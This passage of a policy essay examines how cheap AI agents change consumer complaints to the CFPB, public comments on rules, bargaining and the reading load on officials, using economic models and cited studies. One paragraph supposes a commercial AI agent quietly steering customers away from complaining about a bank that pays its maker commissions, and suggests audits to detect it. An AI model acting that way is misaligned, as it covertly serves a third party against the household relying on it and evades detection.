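The relief rate may be lower because copied and unfounded complaints diluted the genuine ones, or because companies became less afraid of the CFPB. Consumer Federation of America's *Trump's CFPB to Nearly a Million Americans* (2025) argues for the second explanation, pointing out that the agency had largely suspended enforcement. It reports that relief fell below 5 per cent in November 2025 and 1 per cent in December, but many of those complaints were still open, so the final rates could be much higher. Both explanations could be true, and the totals are not enough to tell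 them apart.

The same article counted 836,588 complaints still "in progress" that December. That was only about 46 days' worth at the year's average rate, and companies may take up to 60 days over a difficult complaint. By 2 March 2026, only about 0.03 per cent of the 2025 complaints, or roughly 2,000, were waiting for the CFPB to act. The agency has since redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, so future figures will not be comparable with earlier ones.

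*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae, which found that people increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that these complaints differ measurably in their language. Comparing success rates can mislead about whether AI helps a complaint succeed, because some kinds of complaint win relief more often than others. Frank on Fraud concluded that complaint templates work because complaints using them won non-monetary relief 45.8 per cent of the time, against 20.6 per cent for complaints in general. But most of the popular templates concern credit reports, where such relief is common, while only 5 per cent of complaints about bank accounts get it. Templates could therefore look successful even if their wording made no difference, and so could AI if people used it mainly for certain kinds of complaint. A fair test would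 compare complaints about the same problem, with AI rewriting a randomly chosen subset.

The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Since 4 February 2026, it has warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed it with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center objected in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements". Anyone creating an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number. The CFPB has also proposed cutting its complaint staff by 40 per cent from its level at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Schmitz and colleagues note that obstacles and fees are the quickest defence against a surge, but that they deter poor and vulnerable people most. By making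 complaints easier to file, AI agents can therefore leave some people worse off than before, if officials respond with barriers that people without an agent cannot pass.

### The household example at one dollar

Suppose an AI agent cuts the cost of commenting in the docket example from $300 to $1. Each of the million households, with $20 at stake, will now comment if its comment raises the chance of stopping the rule by more than 5 percentage points.

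If a single good comment is sure to stop the rule, free-riding does little damage. Each household would rather a neighbour commented, but staying silent risks $20 to save $1. Suppose the households cannot coordinate and all reason alike. Each will then comment just often enough to leave a 5 per cent chance that nobody else does, because the expected loss from staying silent then equals the $1 cost of commenting. On average only three of the million households comment, but there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one does.

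Officials are seldom so easily persuaded. Suppose instead that each household's comment adds only one chance in a million of stopping the rule. Commenting is then worth 0.002 cents to the household, so using an agent would lose money even at one cent. No household has a reason to contribute a dollar, even though together they could spend $1 million to save $20 million.

Complaints avoid this free-rider problem. If a household has a 30 per cent chance of getting its own $20 back, a complaint that costs $1 has an expected return of $6. The household can't rely on its neighbours, because their complaints won't return its money. Cheap agents should therefore produce many more complaints and appeals than comments on rules, unless people have another reason to comment.

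One shared agent could also represent all the households. If it did $10,000 worth of work, each household would pay one cent without having to do anything. The agent would need funding from a small compulsory charge, like those that fund many utility advocates.

A shared agent can also be better for the institution that receives its work. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private benefits into collective ones when the private ones cannot scale. If a company has overcharged a million customers in the same way, one well-documented complaint that leads to a refund for everyone is better than a million separate complaints that each need an answer.

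### Agents that bargain or ask questions

Some writers hope that agents will bargain for people as well as file papers. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier has proposed "Coasean bargaining at scale", named after the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that people can often bargain their way to the most valuable outcome if negotiating costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, describes Krier's idea as personal AI agents replacing shared formal rules with millions or billions of private negotiations.

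In the docket example, the rule would bring the firm $10 million and cost the households $20 million. If the firm needed the households' consent, it could not afford to compensate them and would give up. If the firm had a right to the rule, the households could pay it $12 each to drop the idea. The firm would receive $12 million, and each household would save $8.

But a household that refused to pay would save the full $20 if enough others paid, so an agent that serves its household well will hold out. Making payment conditional on everyone else paying would remove the temptation, but then a single refusal among a million households would end the deal. Agents can make negotiation almost free, but that doesn't solve the free-rider problem. Agents are more promising in disputes between a few neighbours, where everyone can see who is holding out.

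Broughel thinks replacing shared rules in this way is unrealistic. So does Nicholas Caputo, a law professor who proposes keeping public agencies and making them easier to question. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that governments need expertise to deal with complex technology, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. Procedures meant to solve this problem have added to the complexity. The EPA took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

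Caputo argues that AI could translate technical material and let outsiders search enormous records for the assumptions behind a decision. This would reduce the reading costs that drive small groups out of rulemaking. The charity in the earlier example valued its chance of improving the rule at $400, so taking part would be worthwhile again if an agent could find the rule's weak points for $50.

He also proposes three legal changes to control how agencies themselves use AI:

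- Each agency would keep a file on every AI system involved in a decision, covering its purpose, tests and changes.
- An update that effectively changed a rule would require a new public process.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly, instead of deferring to their expertise.

An outsider's agent could use those files to look for mistakes, but somebody would still need a reason to send it.

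Cheap expertise might also weaken some lobbies directly. Max Molden, writing for Econlib in 2026, applies Olson's later work to the German tax system, whose complexity gives tax consultants a living. If AI can handle the tax rules cheaply, the consultants will have less money to defend the rules. But Molden expects them to lobby first for a law invalidating AI-prepared returns that a human professional hasn't approved. Taxpayers would gain from defeating that law, but most would have little reason to fight it, so they would face the usual problem of diffuse interests before AI could help them.

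Delegating to an agent also has drawbacks. Someone who writes to a regulator may learn about the issue or change their mind in the process, but may never think about it if an agent files the comment instead. An agent shared by a million households also has to decide what they want, and they may disagree.

### Whether the agent works for the household

Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents cost money, so wealthier people may benefit most. Falling prices will not remove the gap if success depends on having a better agent than the other side. A firm with $10 million at stake can easily spend $10,000 on the best model and an expert to direct it, while a household with $20 at stake cannot. Pooling their money would let the households match the firm for a cent each, which is another argument for a shared agent.

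An agent may also serve its supplier at the household's expense. People have already made money from the CFPB's complaint system by claiming to help consumers. In early 2025, TikTok influencers urged followers to file CFPB complaints to collect from a nonexistent settlement with the payment service Zelle, and asked them for money. Zelle's parent company said the CFPB received about 15,000 complaints about the service in two months, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*.

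An AI company could also favour its own interests less visibly. For example, if it earns a commission from a bank, its agent might be slightly less likely to advise customers to complain about that bank. No single customer could detect the pattern, but a random audit could reveal it by comparing the agent's advice on identical problems with the bank and with a competitor.

### More to read and nobody to read it

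When both sides have cheap agents, the agents' efforts may offset each other and leave the official with far more to read. A standard economic model of contests illustrates this, assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the submissions. If the firm has $10 million at stake and the households share an agent that acts on their full $20 million loss, the firm will spend about $2.2 million and the households about $4.4 million, and the households will win two-thirds of the time.

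| Cost of one submission | Total spending | Submissions | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $6.7 million | 22,000 | about 1 year |
| $1 | $6.7 million | 6.7 million | about 300 years |

In this model, cheaper submissions don't save either side money, because each side spends the savings on more submissions. Their chances of winning also stay the same, but there is 300 times as much to read. The model is exaggerated, since federal agencies don't have to give any weight to the volume of submissions. But it describes any process in which each side believes it must answer everything the other files.

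Courts are especially exposed because they usually have to deal with each claim. Schmitz and colleagues cite German social courts that attribute much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. There is no evidence that claimants became more likely to win.

Officials could have AI do the reading, and governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Most of these tools handle a single step, such as sorting public comments. If they take on more steps, the official may see only an AI summary of arguments that other AI systems wrote. Whoever designs the summary then has much of the influence that industry gained by constantly tracking the EPA's rules. The official remains formally in charge but may not be able to tell whether the summary left out an important comment.

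Limits on the length and number of submissions would help more than faster reading. An agency could accept one submission of up to 20 pages each from the firm and the households' shared agent, and let each answer the other once. A person could read all of that in an afternoon. Individuals would still need a way to object if the shared agent did not represent their views.

### Better-looking justifications

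A government that could read everything might still not make better decisions. Broughel, an economist replying to a related essay by Caputo, argues that incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. He thinks officials often settle important questions before the formal process begins. If so, AI will help them write more convincing justifications for decisions they have already made.

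Courts might encourage this, since they already push American agencies to write long, defensive explanations. With AI, an agency could answer every objection in polished prose with almost no effort. A judge checking whether the agency gave reasons would find plenty, whether or not they influenced the decision.

Broughel also expects agencies to become less well informed once anyone can easily produce a detailed comment. Officials may discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. This is the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer so little that owners of good cars stop selling. The CFPB's experience partly fits the argument, since the agency says it can no longer rely on complaints as a picture of the market. But a claim that somebody can check is still useful, however little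 effort it took to write. For example, a bank can look up whether it charged a fee twice, and an engineer can test whether a monitor works in a brick kiln.

Broughel's account of the formal process may be too bleak. He cites a GAO survey of 52 programme offices, almost all of which reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. The officials were describing their own conduct, and the survey does not show whether the changes were important. Still, consumer advocates probably lowered utilities' returns a little by using the same formal tools of evidence, written reasons and appeals.

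Caputo answers that AI could change the incentives too, if legislators, courts and the public used it to examine decisions directly. Officials have a reason to avoid relying on false assumptions if they expect a capable opponent to find them. Caputo accepts that this will probably require legal reform, and that more capable government may not be more accountable. One useful reform would be to require agencies to publish their predictions of a rule's costs and benefits in a form that anyone's AI agent could compare with the results a few years later. An agency would find it harder to explain away a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten than to write a persuasive justification for a bad rule.
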